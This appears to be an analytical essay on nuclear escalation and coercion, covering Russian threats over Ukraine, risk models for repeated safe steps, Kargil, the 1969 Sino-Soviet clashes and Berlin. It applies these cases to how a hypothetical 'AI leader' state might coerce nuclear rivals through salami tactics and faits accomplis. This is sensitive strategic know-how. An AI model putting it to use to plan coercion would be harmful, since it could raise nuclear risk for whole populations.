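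Moscow objected at nearly every stage of Western arms deliveries to Ukraine. Putin said in June 2022 that Russia would hit new targets if Ukraine received longer-range missiles, and in September the foreign ministry called such missiles a red line that would make the United States a party to the war. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, threatened "Judgment Day" if Ukraine attacked Crimea, and Ukraine then attacked it many times. Russia bombarded Ukraine's cities and power grid but did not openly attack any of the NATO countries supplying the weapons, though NATO accuses it of sabotage and arson in Europe. The closest it came to a nuclear response was to station tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in Belarus under Russian control.

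### The nuclear scare of autumn 2022

The most dangerous period began with Ukraine's breakthrough near Kharkiv. On 21 September 2022 Putin said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian provinces that his army only partly controlled. By then Ukraine was advancing on Kherson, the capital of one of those provinces, so it was attacking what Moscow called Russian soil.

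American intelligence had meanwhile picked up what the journalist Bob Woodward calls credible conversations in the Kremlin about using nuclear weapons. According to ABC News' *US scrambled to urge Putin not to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine*, which summarises Woodward's book *War*, the estimated chance of Russian nuclear use rose from 5% to 10% and then to 50%. The 50% figure applied if Ukrainian forces surrounded 30,000 Russian troops at Kherson. Kühn (2026), in *What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis*, gives the American estimate as "fifty percent or higher" and considers much about the episode still contested. *Russian Officials Talk Nuclear War, U.S. Intelligence Says* (Bugos, 2022) reported that American officials disagreed at the time about what the Russian conversations meant.

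Washington responded with warnings and reassurance. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin told his Russian counterpart on 21 October that nuclear use would make the United States reconsider its limits on aid to Ukraine. Officials also signaled that they planned a severe conventional response. The top American and Russian generals discussed the conditions in Russia's doctrine by phone, and Chinese leader Xi Jinping spoke out against nuclear use. On 27 October Putin said Russia saw no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

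In November 2022 Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, weeks after claiming it as Russian territory, and did not use nuclear weapons. The withdrawal is good evidence that Moscow's promise to defend the annexed land by all means was partly a bluff. It is much weaker evidence about what Putin would have done if Ukraine had trapped his army, because most of the troops escaped across the Dnipro. Interfax-Ukraine's *USA forces AFU to allow 30,000-strong Russian group to quietly retreat* (2025) relays a claim from Woodward's book that Washington made Ukraine let them go. If the claim is true, the United States deliberately avoided the event it thought most likely to cause nuclear use.

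### Kursk, long-range strikes and Spider's Web

For two years, Biden did not let Ukraine fire American weapons into Russia. He made an exception in May 2024 for targets just across the border from Kharkiv. In August Ukraine went much further on its own, sending troops into Russia's Kursk region and seizing several hundred square miles. *The new red line*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called it the first invasion of Russia since the Second World War and noted that Moscow had not even taken steps to prepare nuclear weapons for use. Russia fought back with conventional forces, later joined by North Korean troops, and recovered nearly all the land by spring 2025.

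Russia's warnings about long-range strikes were more specific. Putin said in September 2024 that if Ukraine fired Western missiles deep into Russia, NATO would be at war with Russia, because Ukraine could not use them without NATO's satellites and personnel. Two weeks later he proposed the changes to nuclear doctrine that he signed in November. Biden at first withheld permission for the strikes, then gave it in mid-November, and Ukraine fired American missiles at Bryansk within days. Britain allowed similar strikes with its Storm Shadow missiles.

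Putin did not treat NATO as being at war with Russia. On 21 November Russia fired an Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable ballistic missile, at the city of Dnipro. The missile carried no nuclear warhead, and Russia notified the United States shortly before the launch. Putin said Russia was entitled to strike military sites in countries whose weapons hit Russian territory, but Russia has not openly done so.

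On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine attacked bombers that form part of Russia's nuclear forces. Its agents hid more than 100 drones in trucks, drove them close to several Russian airbases, including one in Siberia, and launched them from there. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those. Ukraine had kept the plan secret, so Moscow had given no specific warning beyond its doctrine's clause on attacks that disrupt a nuclear response. Putin told President Trump that he would have to respond, and on 6 June Russia launched more than 400 drones and 40 missiles at Ukrainian cities, an attack similar to many others in the war.

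The attack probably did not cross the line in the doctrine, since Russia's submarines and land-based missiles could still retaliate. But it showed that a nuclear state can lose part of its deterrent in one day without responding with nuclear weapons. In *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, Stulberg (2026) worries that repeated small losses of strategic forces could add up until Moscow saw a reason to strike first, even though no single loss had been enough.

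### Threats since the summer of 2025

The threats continued under Trump. After Medvedev threatened nuclear war in July 2025, Trump said he would station two nuclear submarines in "appropriate regions". Russia has since fired more Oreshniks, bringing the total to three by September 2026 (Mukhina 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*). None of the three carried a nuclear warhead.

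On 1 October 2026 Putin warned that an attack on Kaliningrad would raise the question of using "all types of weapons". He also said that Western help with Ukraine's deep strikes amounted to direct involvement in the war, Hindustan Times' *Russia-Ukraine tensions rising* reported. The same day, Ukraine announced the first combat use of its own FP-7 ballistic missile. Russia intensified its air attacks on Kyiv, calling them retribution, and urged foreign diplomats to leave the city.

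In November 2026 Medvedev claimed that Ukraine and NATO had already crossed Russia's threshold for nuclear use. Sanders (2026), in *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, quotes him as adding that Russia also considers whether retaliation would be proportionate to the damage. On this account, crossing the threshold permits Russia to use nuclear weapons but does not commit it to doing so. Fakti.bg's *Medvedev threatens nuclear weapons again* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, saw the statement as intimidation and did not think that years of Ukrainian strikes on Russia had made nuclear use more likely.

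### How much ten safe steps prove

Whether each safe crossing makes the next one safer depends on where the danger comes from. Suppose a state plans a series of increasingly harsh steps against a nuclear-armed rival and believes that the first carries a 5% risk of nuclear use. It takes ten steps without nuclear use.

If the rival's red line is fixed, a step taken after several safe ones is more dangerous than the first. For example, if the line is equally likely to be at any of 20 positions, the first step has a 5% chance of crossing it. Ten safe steps rule out ten of those positions, so the next step has a 10% chance.

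If instead every step carries the same risk, perhaps of an accident or a rash decision, but nobody knows how large that risk is, each safe step makes the next one look safer. The initial uncertainty could be described by a Beta(1,19) distribution, a spread of possible risks that averages 5% and carries as much weight as having watched 20 earlier steps, one of which ended in disaster. After ten safe steps, that becomes one disaster in 30, and the estimated risk falls to 3.3%.

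After *n* safe steps, the risk of the next one is 1/(20 − *n*) if the line is fixed, so it rises with each safe step. If every step carries the same unknown risk, it is 1/(20 + *n*), so it falls.

| Safe steps so far | Risk of next step, fixed line | Risk of next step, constant unknown risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 4% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 15 | 20% | 2.9% |
| 19 | 100% | 2.6% |

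Ten safe steps in a row are only weak evidence of which model is right, because their chance is 50% with a fixed line and about 66% with a constant risk. A government that began by thinking the two models equally plausible should then give the constant-risk model a probability of about 57%. Averaging the two models' estimates with those weights gives a 6.2% risk for the next step, so this government should be more worried after ten safe steps than it was before the first.

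Neither model covers a red line that moves. If a rival's threshold falls when its army is losing, ten safe steps during a stalemate are little evidence that an eleventh would be safe during a rout. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat quoted in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, warned that a state advancing in small steps will probably not know when it has crossed a red line.

Small risks also accumulate. If each of 20 steps carries an independent 1% risk of disaster, the risk across all 20 is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). An AI leader using salami tactics, a series of gains each too small to provoke a severe response, might approve every step because 1% seemed tolerable, without considering whether the whole series justified an 18% risk.

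The total would be much lower if the risks were not independent. Suppose the 1% were the chance that the rival's ruler was reckless enough to respond to the very first provocation. One safe step would then show that the ruler was almost certainly not that reckless, so the total for 20 steps would stay close to 1%.

### Were Russia's threats hollow or untested?

Many critics of Western caution think Russia's threats were always bluffs. Polish foreign minister Radosław Sikorski argued that Putin was already doing everything he was willing to do, according to The Cipher Brief's *Are Putin's Red Lines Real Threats or Hollow Bluffs*. Chatham House criticized Western governments for avoiding escalation instead of managing it, and said that supplying "too little, just in time" prolonged the war and did great harm to Ukraine. If these critics are right, Biden could have sent tanks and long-range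 missiles in 2022 and Russia would have acted much the same. Desyatnikov (2026), in *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, accepts that the threats limited American aid under Biden but argues that they had lost their force by late October 2025.

Others think the threats were never tested, because each Western step was small, NATO never sent its own forces to fight, and Russia's army escaped from Kherson. *Escalation Management in Ukraine* finds it plausible that Russia held back partly because NATO did. PONARS Eurasia's *All Blushes of Autumn* agrees that some of Moscow's red lines were only tools of coercion, but judges that the West has probably not crossed the real ones. Successfully crossing red lines also creates a danger because, as ICDS points out, governments that stop believing vague threats become more willing to test them.

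Both readings predict that Russia would not have used nuclear weapons so far, so that fact alone cannot show which is right. The Kursk incursion and Operation Spider's Web support the first reading, because Ukraine acted suddenly and in secret, without the gradual steps that supposedly kept Russia calm. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia could retaliate with conventional weapons without risking a war with NATO. Neither operation shows how Russia would have reacted if American forces had done the same.

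Russian records from autumn 2022 would be the most useful evidence. If they showed that Putin had ordered preparations for a nuclear strike and then stopped because of the American warnings, the case for caution would be much stronger. If the generals' conversations turned out to be routine planning, or talk that they wanted Washington to overhear, the threats would look like bluffs. The best evidence available outside Russia is physical. Perkovich expects that a real move towards nuclear use would probably involve visible changes to warheads and delivery systems, along with a specific demand. If Russia moved warheads out of storage after some Western steps but not others, that would show which steps it took seriously.

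Russia lost territory when Ukraine invaded Kursk in August 2024, but it first launched its Oreshnik missile in response to strikes with Western missiles that November. Moscow may therefore care more about whether NATO is directly involved than about how much damage it suffers. This is only one comparison, and the Oreshnik may not have been ready in August. But if the pattern is real, Russia's tolerance of Ukrainian attacks is a poor guide to what a nuclear state would accept from an AI leader that attacked it directly.

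## Limited conflict between nuclear-armed states

Nuclear-armed states have fought each other directly only a few times. The best-known theory about when they will is the stability–instability paradox, which holds that stable nuclear deterrence makes lower-level conflict safer to start and so more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the reasoning in 1965, and Robert Jervis developed it in two books in the 1980s.

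### Why nuclear stability might cause smaller wars

Snyder assumed that both sides had second-strike capability and knew it. In that case, neither would start a nuclear war to avoid a limited defeat. If so, nuclear weapons do little to deter limited attacks, and the side with stronger conventional forces can launch such attacks without much fear of a nuclear response.

Cold War planners worried that nuclear weapons would not deter a Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, counts fewer than 25 effective NATO divisions in 1955, against about 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western Soviet Union. As the Soviet arsenal grew, an American threat to start a nuclear war over West Germany became harder to believe. Washington responded by making escalation more likely. It stationed troops and short-range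 nuclear weapons in the path of an invasion, and it planned limited nuclear strikes that a president might actually order. The Soviet Union never invaded. Kapur thinks this suggests the measures worked, though Moscow may never have meant to attack.

Snyder also considered that governments may avoid small wars for fear that they will grow. He thought a stable nuclear balance probably still made small wars more likely, but that this fear heavily qualified the effect. Jervis put more weight on the fear of escalation, because leaders cannot be sure of controlling a war once it starts.

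Whether a state attacks a nuclear-armed rival can depend on small differences in its estimate of the risk of accidental nuclear war. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, a working paper by Kroenig and Trager (2015), models a state that compares what it already holds with its chance of winning everything in dispute, minus the losses from fighting. If the state holds 40% of the stake, has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and expects losses from the war equal to 20% of it, fighting is worth 50%, so it attacks. In the model, nuclear war happens only if a government chooses it. If the war could also turn nuclear by accident, with losses equal to 20 times the stake, a 0.5% chance of that would wipe out the gain from attacking. A leader who put the risk at 0.1% would still attack, and one who put it at 1% would not. Nobody can measure the risk that finely, so two sensible governments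 could reach opposite decisions.

### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. They killed 31 and wounded 14, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010). China's losses remain unknown. Larger forces fought there again on 15 March, in a clash the Soviets probably started. More clashes followed along the border over the next few months, but neither country launched an invasion.

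Mao meant the ambush as a deterrent. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was building up its forces near China, and he wanted to show that China would resist. Moscow saw the ambush as aggression and offered negotiations while hinting that it might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear sites. Beijing ignored the hints until 27 August, when CIA director Richard Helms told the press that Soviet officials had been asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China. Beijing agreed to negotiate within weeks.

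Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence, and it worked even though Moscow was probably bluffing. It also nearly escalated out of control. Chinese leaders became convinced that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, fled Beijing, and on 18 October put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in their history.

The talks opened that month but produced no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Moscow accepted Chinese ownership of Zhenbao in a 1991 border agreement. Soviet pressure had secured a meeting, but it also led China to seek a counterweight in the Soviet Union's other main rival, the United States, whose president visited Beijing in 1972.

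The 1969 Sino-Soviet border fighting is poor evidence for the stability-instability paradox. China had tested its first bomb less than five years earlier and did not trust its small arsenal to deter the Soviet Union, so the two states lacked the mutual second-strike capability that Snyder assumed. Gerson also finds that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision to attack. The more relevant point for an AI leader is that China fired first despite being much weaker, and that the Soviet Union misread its reasons.

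### Kargil and Kapur's objection to the paradox

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and were at war within a year. Most scholars blamed the war on the stability–instability paradox. Kapur disagrees, because in South Asia the weaker state, Pakistan, is the one that wants to change the borders. It wants more of Kashmir, while India would accept the Line of Control, the de facto border there, as permanent.

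Kapur argues that nuclear instability caused the violence between India and Pakistan. If nuclear escalation were unlikely, Pakistan would not dare to attack, because India could respond with a full-scale invasion. Pakistan might hold its own for a few weeks, but after about six weeks India could field 28 divisions to Pakistan's 21, and over several months India would win. In Kapur's view, Pakistan can attack because India fears that a full-scale war would turn nuclear. The same fear makes other governments want to mediate, and Pakistan hoped mediation would get it a better deal over Kashmir.

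Pakistan's operation at Kargil, in the mountains of Indian-held Kashmir, fits his description. Pakistani soldiers disguised as local militants began crossing the Line of Control in late 1998 and seized positions up to 12 kilometres beyond it. They wanted to cut the supply lines to Indian troops on the Siachen Glacier, which both countries claim. India discovered them in May 1999 and retook the heights peak by peak with infantry, artillery and air strikes, but did not cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July, after Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif went to Washington and signed an American-drafted agreement to restore the line. More than 1,000 soldiers died on both sides combined, according to *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia* (Kapur, 2008).

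Pakistani officials told Kapur that their nuclear weapons had made the operation possible. It is less clear whether those weapons kept India from crossing the line. General V.P. Malik, then India's army chief, said that India held back mainly to win international support and would have crossed if the battle had gone badly. Indian leaders had an obvious reason to deny that Pakistan had frightened them, but Kapur argues that they readily admitted its weapons had ruled out a full-scale war, so they had little reason to lie about why they didn't cross the line.

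The political scientist Michael Cohen defends the paradox. He sees strong similarities between South Asia and Cold War Europe, and he denies that instability encourages challenges to the status quo in the long run. He argues that leaders' psychology matters, and that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have moderated his policy after the frightening crisis of 2002.

That crisis began when militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001. India blamed two Pakistan-backed groups and mobilised 500,000 troops. Pakistan mobilised in response, and about a million soldiers faced each other. India demanded that Pakistan stop militants from crossing into Kashmir and hand over 20 wanted men. Musharraf banned both groups and, under American pressure, promised to end infiltration permanently. India demobilised from October 2002 without attacking. It never got the 20 men, and the Indian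 government still counted 1,667 terrorist incidents in Kashmir in 2006. Kapur attributes Pakistan's reduced support for militants mainly to the changed American attitude after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so India's mobilisation may explain only part of the reduction.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India became bolder over the next two decades. In 2016 it said that its commandos had raided militants across the Line of Control, which Pakistan denied, and in 2019 it bombed what it called a training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan proper. It went further after the Kashmir killings of April 2025, firing missiles on 7 May at nine sites that it said militants used. Some of the sites were in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province and home to much of its army. India stressed that it had not targeted the Pakistani military.

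Pakistan said it shot down several Indian jets that night, using Chinese-built fighters. India later admitted losing aircraft but did not say how many. Both sides then used drones, artillery and missiles until 10 May, when India struck a series of Pakistani air bases. One of them, Nur Khan, is close to the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan fired back at Indian bases, and President Trump announced a ceasefire the same day. India insisted that the two militaries had arranged it directly.

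Pakistan reported more than 50 dead, most of them civilians, and India reported more than 20. India claimed to have killed over 100 militants. Neither side sent ground troops across the border. But India's strikes on Pakistani air bases went well beyond anything it had risked at Kargil, and they came close to what Pakistan might have mistaken for an attack on its nuclear command.

India aimed to punish Pakistan and deter future attacks. Pakistan made no public promise to act against militants as part of the ceasefire, and India kept the Indus Waters Treaty suspended. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that India would answer any further terrorist attack on its own terms and would not give in to nuclear blackmail. Pakistan's government celebrated the fighting as a victory and promoted the army chief, Asim Munir, to field marshal. The strikes seem to have strengthened the Pakistani army's position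 at home.

### Do nuclear pairs fight more small wars?

A few cases cannot show whether nuclear states clash more often than they would without the weapons, so political scientists have compared many pairs of countries. For each year, they record whether a pair fought a war or had a lesser dispute, such as a threat or show of force. They then estimate how nuclear weapons change the odds of conflict, controlling for other influences.

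Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that the odds of war dropped sharply when both states had nuclear weapons and rose when only one did. He concluded that the weapons prevented major wars between nuclear states while leaving more room for smaller conflicts, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller (2013) reran Rauchhaus's analysis using his data and code. His estimate implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a figure Bell and Miller traced to a computational error. No such pair had fought a war, and an ordinary regression cannot reliably estimate the odds of an event that never occurs in the data.

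Bell and Miller reported in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that, using methods they considered more suitable, pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs, and were neither more nor less prone to small conflicts. They point out that most nuclear states are far apart and that a conventional war between great powers would be ruinous anyway. Past hostility also matters. India and Pakistan had fought three wars before their 1998 nuclear tests, so their later clashes cannot simply be attributed to nuclear weapons.

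Their result does not refute the paradox, because a study of so few pairs could easily miss a real effect. Kroenig and Trager compared nuclear pairs with each other and found a very large effect. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. A dispute was more than ten times as likely in a stable pair as in an unstable one, a 950% increase in probability. But they had only 46 disputes, from 1950 to 1992, so a few quarrelsome pairs could account for much of the result.

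Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers count. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to have them. This matches the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union avoided fighting each other directly but backed opposite sides in wars elsewhere. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, found that in international crises from 1945 to 2000, states facing a nuclear-armed opponent used less violence, although crises were about as common. The statistical evidence for the paradox is therefore strongest for proxy wars and doubtful for direct clashes.

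### What limited conflict could win for an AI leader

| Crisis | Who began it | Main aim | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | China | Deter Soviet pressure | Soviet nuclear threats, then talks that settled nothing for over a decade |
| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistan | Force India off the Siachen Glacier and attract mediation | Pakistan withdrew and the Line of Control was restored |
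| India–Pakistan standoff, 2001–02 | India mobilised after a militant attack | End infiltration and obtain 20 wanted men | Pakistani promises, partly kept, and no handover |
| India–Pakistan fighting, 2025 | India struck after a militant attack | Punish Pakistan and deter attacks | Ceasefire with no public Pakistani concession |

The side that began each of these crises gained no lasting territory at the time. Stronger states did better at reversing a rival's gains, as India did at Kargil, than at making new gains. The most that either the Soviet Union or India obtained by pressure was an agreement to talk or a promise it could not enforce. These rivals were not all evenly matched, since by Kapur's figures India's economy was more than seven times the size of Pakistan's in the early 2000s.

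An AI leader might have a much larger military advantage over its rival than India has over Pakistan, particularly in drones and missile defence. It could win limited battles with fewer losses, which might make it willing to fight more of them. But its superior forces would help only while both sides kept the conflict limited. Using enough force to make the rival comply might lead it to see the war as a threat to its survival, but with less force, the rival could accept its losses and still refuse. Keeping the conflict limited would also reduce the leader's advantage, because a brief fight over one border district involves only a small part of each side's forces. A rival could reduce that advantage further by getting weapons from another country, as Pakistan did with Chinese aircraft.

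The weaker state is just as free to act below the nuclear threshold. It can arm insurgents, seize a remote outpost or sabotage equipment, and the leader must then decide whether a small provocation is worth a war with a nuclear power. At Kargil, Pakistan failed mainly because India could retake the ground without crossing the Line of Control. An AI leader with commitments worldwide would have many places to defend and could not count on such favourable conditions everywhere.

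In Kroenig and Trager's model, if either side could gain by striking first, both expect a conventional war to turn nuclear, so neither dares to start one. This suggests that an AI leader that boasted it could find its rival's submarines would make its own limited wars more dangerous, even if the submarines were still safe. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute predicts that AI will help states hide their weapons as well as find them, and questions whether states could judge in real time who was ahead. A leader that wanted room for limited conflict would have to persuade its rival that the rival's deterrent was secure, but a rival that felt more secure would also be freer to start limited conflicts of its own.

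## How a weaker nuclear state can push back by raising the risk of war

A weaker nuclear state cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over most disputes. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a threat that a sane government could carry out, "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war can still make one more likely, for example by sending troops where they may clash with the other side's. Accident, panic or a commander's mistake could then turn a clash into nuclear war. Schelling compared this to rocking a boat that two people share. The person rocking it doesn't want to drown, but the other may agree to terms to make the rocking stop. He called the resulting contest a competition in risk-taking, won by the side willing to run the greater risk.

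A weaker nuclear state can raise the risk of war in several ways. It can move its missile launchers off their bases, where they are harder to find but also harder to control, and let field commanders decide when to fire. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of crises between nuclear powers, calls this combination an "asymmetric escalation" posture and says Pakistan has one. A state can also keep nuclear and conventional weapons at the same bases, or run both through the same command system, so that an enemy attacking one might hit the other by mistake.

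These measures make a stronger opponent more careful. On 18 May 1999, during the Kargil war, India's foreign minister resisted using the air force against Pakistani troops because he worried about escalation. The prime minister approved air strikes a week later but barred aircraft from crossing the Line of Control.

### How much risk each side will run

Suppose a challenger demands something that a defender holds, and the crisis has a probability *p* of ending in nuclear disaster before the defender yields. If the challenger backs down, it gains and loses nothing. If it stands firm, it wins and gains *v* with probability 1 − *p*, or suffers a disaster and loses *D* with probability *p*. Standing firm is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*)*v* is at least *pD*, so *p* can be at most *v*/(*v* + *D*).

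The defender already has the thing in dispute, so if it concedes, it loses *v* for certain. If it stands firm, it loses *D* with probability *p* and otherwise loses nothing. It should stand firm as long as *pD* is no more than *v*, so the highest *p* it should accept is *v*/*D*.

Suppose *D* is 100 for both sides. An AI leader that would gain 2 from winning should tolerate a risk of about 2%, while a rival that would lose 30 by conceding should tolerate 30%. If the rival can raise the risk to 3%, a tenth of what it should tolerate, the leader should drop its demand.

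| Value of the stake (*D* = 100) | Highest risk a challenger should run | Highest risk a defender should run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 30% |
| 60 | 37.5% | 60% |

Being the defender matters little in itself when the stake is small. The defender's advantage comes mostly from caring more about the stake. On vital matters, the defender's *v* is close to *D*, so the defender should tolerate almost any risk.

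The AI leader's superior strength appears in neither formula. It could help by reducing *D*, for example through better missile defence, but a leader that stood to gain 2 would match the rival's 30% only if its own loss in a nuclear disaster fell from 100 to below 5. A rival that could do so little damage would effectively have lost its second-strike capability.

These numbers are only illustrations. The formulas give upper limits because they assume that the other side will yield unless disaster comes first, so a leader that doubts this should give up sooner.

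### When military power still matters

The formulas leave out military strength by assumption. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, objects that most theories of brinkmanship also leave it out, although leaders in real crises have had to weigh power against risk. In his model, a challenger that commits more force also makes nuclear war more likely.

A simplified example, not Powell's own, illustrates the trade-off. An AI leader wants an island worth 2 and would lose 100 in a nuclear war. Sending a small force gives it a 50% chance of taking the island and a 0.2% risk of nuclear war, so the attempt is worth about 0.8. A large force raises the chance of success to 90% but the risk to 1.5%, so the attempt is worth less than 0.3. The leader should send the small force, although it will fail half the time. If the large force carried a risk of only 0.5%, it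 would be the better choice, worth about 1.3.

Powell's main result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. A resolute defender tends to keep fighting, which would expose the challenger to the extra risk that a larger force creates. Superior forces can still win a dispute when both sides care about equally, or the leader thinks they do, which qualifies the lesson that only stakes matter. When the rival clearly cares more, the leader has good reason to leave much of its strength unused. The rival can encourage this restraint by dispersing its weapons and delegating authority to use them, which would make risk rise more steeply with force. Powell describes such a balance as less stable, and the rival would face that instability too.

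*Threading the Needle* argues that a threat of limited conventional defeat works only if the challenger can win while keeping within limits on the location, targets, force and duration of the fighting. The challenger also needs a strong second-strike capability, so that the target cannot credibly threaten to escalate. The study finds 13 demands backed by such threats in crises between nuclear powers since 1958 and counts five as successes.

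India successfully coerced Pakistan at Kargil but mostly failed in 2002. At Kargil, it could drive Pakistani soldiers off the heights while staying on its own side of the Line of Control. In 2002, it would have needed at least four to six weeks to take even small areas of Pakistan, so Pakistani officers felt able to refuse most of its demands. The nuclear balance was the same in both crises, and both governments cared about Kashmir each time. If India's ability to win a small, quick victory explains the different outcomes, AI could make coercion easier by giving a leader more ways to win such victories, such as disabling a garrison with drones without bombing the country behind it.

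Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, goes further and argues that using more force can sometimes lower the nuclear risk. Accidents and misread radar signals need time to happen, and lopsided wars end quickly. In his model, the probability that a war turns nuclear is

*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

where *p* is now the defender's chance of winning, *n* is the rate at which accidents turn the war nuclear, and α sets how fast it would otherwise end. Take α as 1 and *n* as 0.1. An evenly matched war then has a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear, while one that either side is 95% likely to win has a chance of about 0.5%.

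Schram thinks this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so forcefully. But Hungary had no nuclear weapons and the West never intervened, so the case offers little evidence of how a nuclear state would react to being overwhelmed. Schram also assumes that the dispute is not existential and that hitting harder does not make an accident more likely at any given moment. He leaves cases where a larger first strike or hurried decisions raise the risk to future research. His argument fits a dispute over a distant island much better than one over a rival's home province. It also implies that the rival has a reason to prolong any war by hiding its forces and fighting on after losing the first battle.

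### Taking a little at a time

An AI leader can avoid much of this danger by presenting its rival with a fait accompli instead of making demands. A fait accompli changes the situation without the rival's consent, so the rival must either accept the change or try to reverse it. Salami tactics are a series of faits accomplis, and *Salami Tactics* (2021) stresses that each gain matters more than it would alone because it can lead to others. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling illustrates these tactics with a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and his parents never find a good moment to punish him.

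States take territory by fait accompli far more often than by threats. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) reports that the political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 such land grabs between 1918 and 2016. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have continued, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), which announces his book *Taking Territory*. The typical challenger now seizes a small area and tries to avoid a war over it.

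A fait accompli sidesteps the threat that leaves something to chance by shifting the first dangerous step from the leader to the rival. If the leader demands an island, the rival can refuse, and the leader must decide whether to attack. If the leader's marines are already on the island, the rival has to start the fighting. This is true even though the island is worth as much to the rival as before, and the rival should run the same risk to recover it as to keep it.

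The leader can also lower the stakes of each demand by taking what it wants in small pieces. Suppose it divides something worth 30 to the rival into 30 pieces worth 1 each. A rival that considers each piece separately will run only a 1% risk of war to keep it, and may end up losing all 30.

The rival should respond to the first piece as if the whole were at stake only if losing that piece makes losing the others more likely. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that it will lose the other 29 as well, the first piece is worth 15.5 to it and justifies a risk of up to 15.5%. If it is sure the leader will stop, the piece is worth 1 and justifies a risk of only 1%. The leader can therefore weaken the rival's response by convincing it that the leader wants nothing more.

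A disproportionate response may also be hard to believe until the rival has made one. With the other common counters, the rival prepares its response in advance. A tripwire is a force too small to win, placed where an attacker must kill some of its soldiers to advance, which would put the defending government under pressure to fight. Stationing one can provoke the other side, and a rival with many exposed interests may not have enough troops for all of them. Linking issues means making it known that a loss in one place will bring a response elsewhere, where the rival is stronger, or will damage the rival's reputation everywhere.

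A state that does none of this invites more probing. North Korea has repeatedly used limited violence to make the American commitment to South Korea look "porous and infirm", as War on the Rocks puts it, while trying not to provoke a major response.

### Berlin, 1948–49 and 1958–61

Berlin lay deep inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, which later became East Germany. The United States, Britain and France held the western half of the city with a garrison that could not have stopped the Soviet army around it. The United States was therefore in roughly the position of a weaker nuclear state facing an AI leader, except that American nuclear forces were much stronger than Soviet ones.

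In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. It did not attack anyone, so the Western powers would have had to fire the first shots to push a convoy through. They had a written Soviet agreement on air routes but only oral assurances about the roads. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) treats the blockade as an example of a state advancing through gaps in its opponent's red lines.

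The Western powers supplied the city by air instead. Moscow could stop the unarmed transport planes only by shooting them down, so it would now have had to start the fighting. It harassed the planes but let them land. Washington also sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a nuclear warning, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949.

For almost ten years afterwards there was no major Berlin crisis, though Soviet forces often harassed Western traffic to the city (George and Smoke, 1974, *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959*). In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to leave, or he would sign a treaty giving East Germany control of their access routes. He expected them to agree because Soviet forces around Berlin were so much stronger.

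This time Moscow needed Western consent, and Washington refused to treat Berlin as a local matter. American plans already said that if Soviet troops blocked a convoy by force, the United States would go to general war instead of sending reinforcements. President Eisenhower told his advisers in December that Moscow should know "our whole stack is in play". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told a senior Soviet visitor that the United States did not want war over Berlin but would not avoid one by retreating wherever it came under pressure. He was linking Berlin to every other American commitment, which raised the stakes far beyond the city's 2.5 million people. Khrushchev let the deadline pass.

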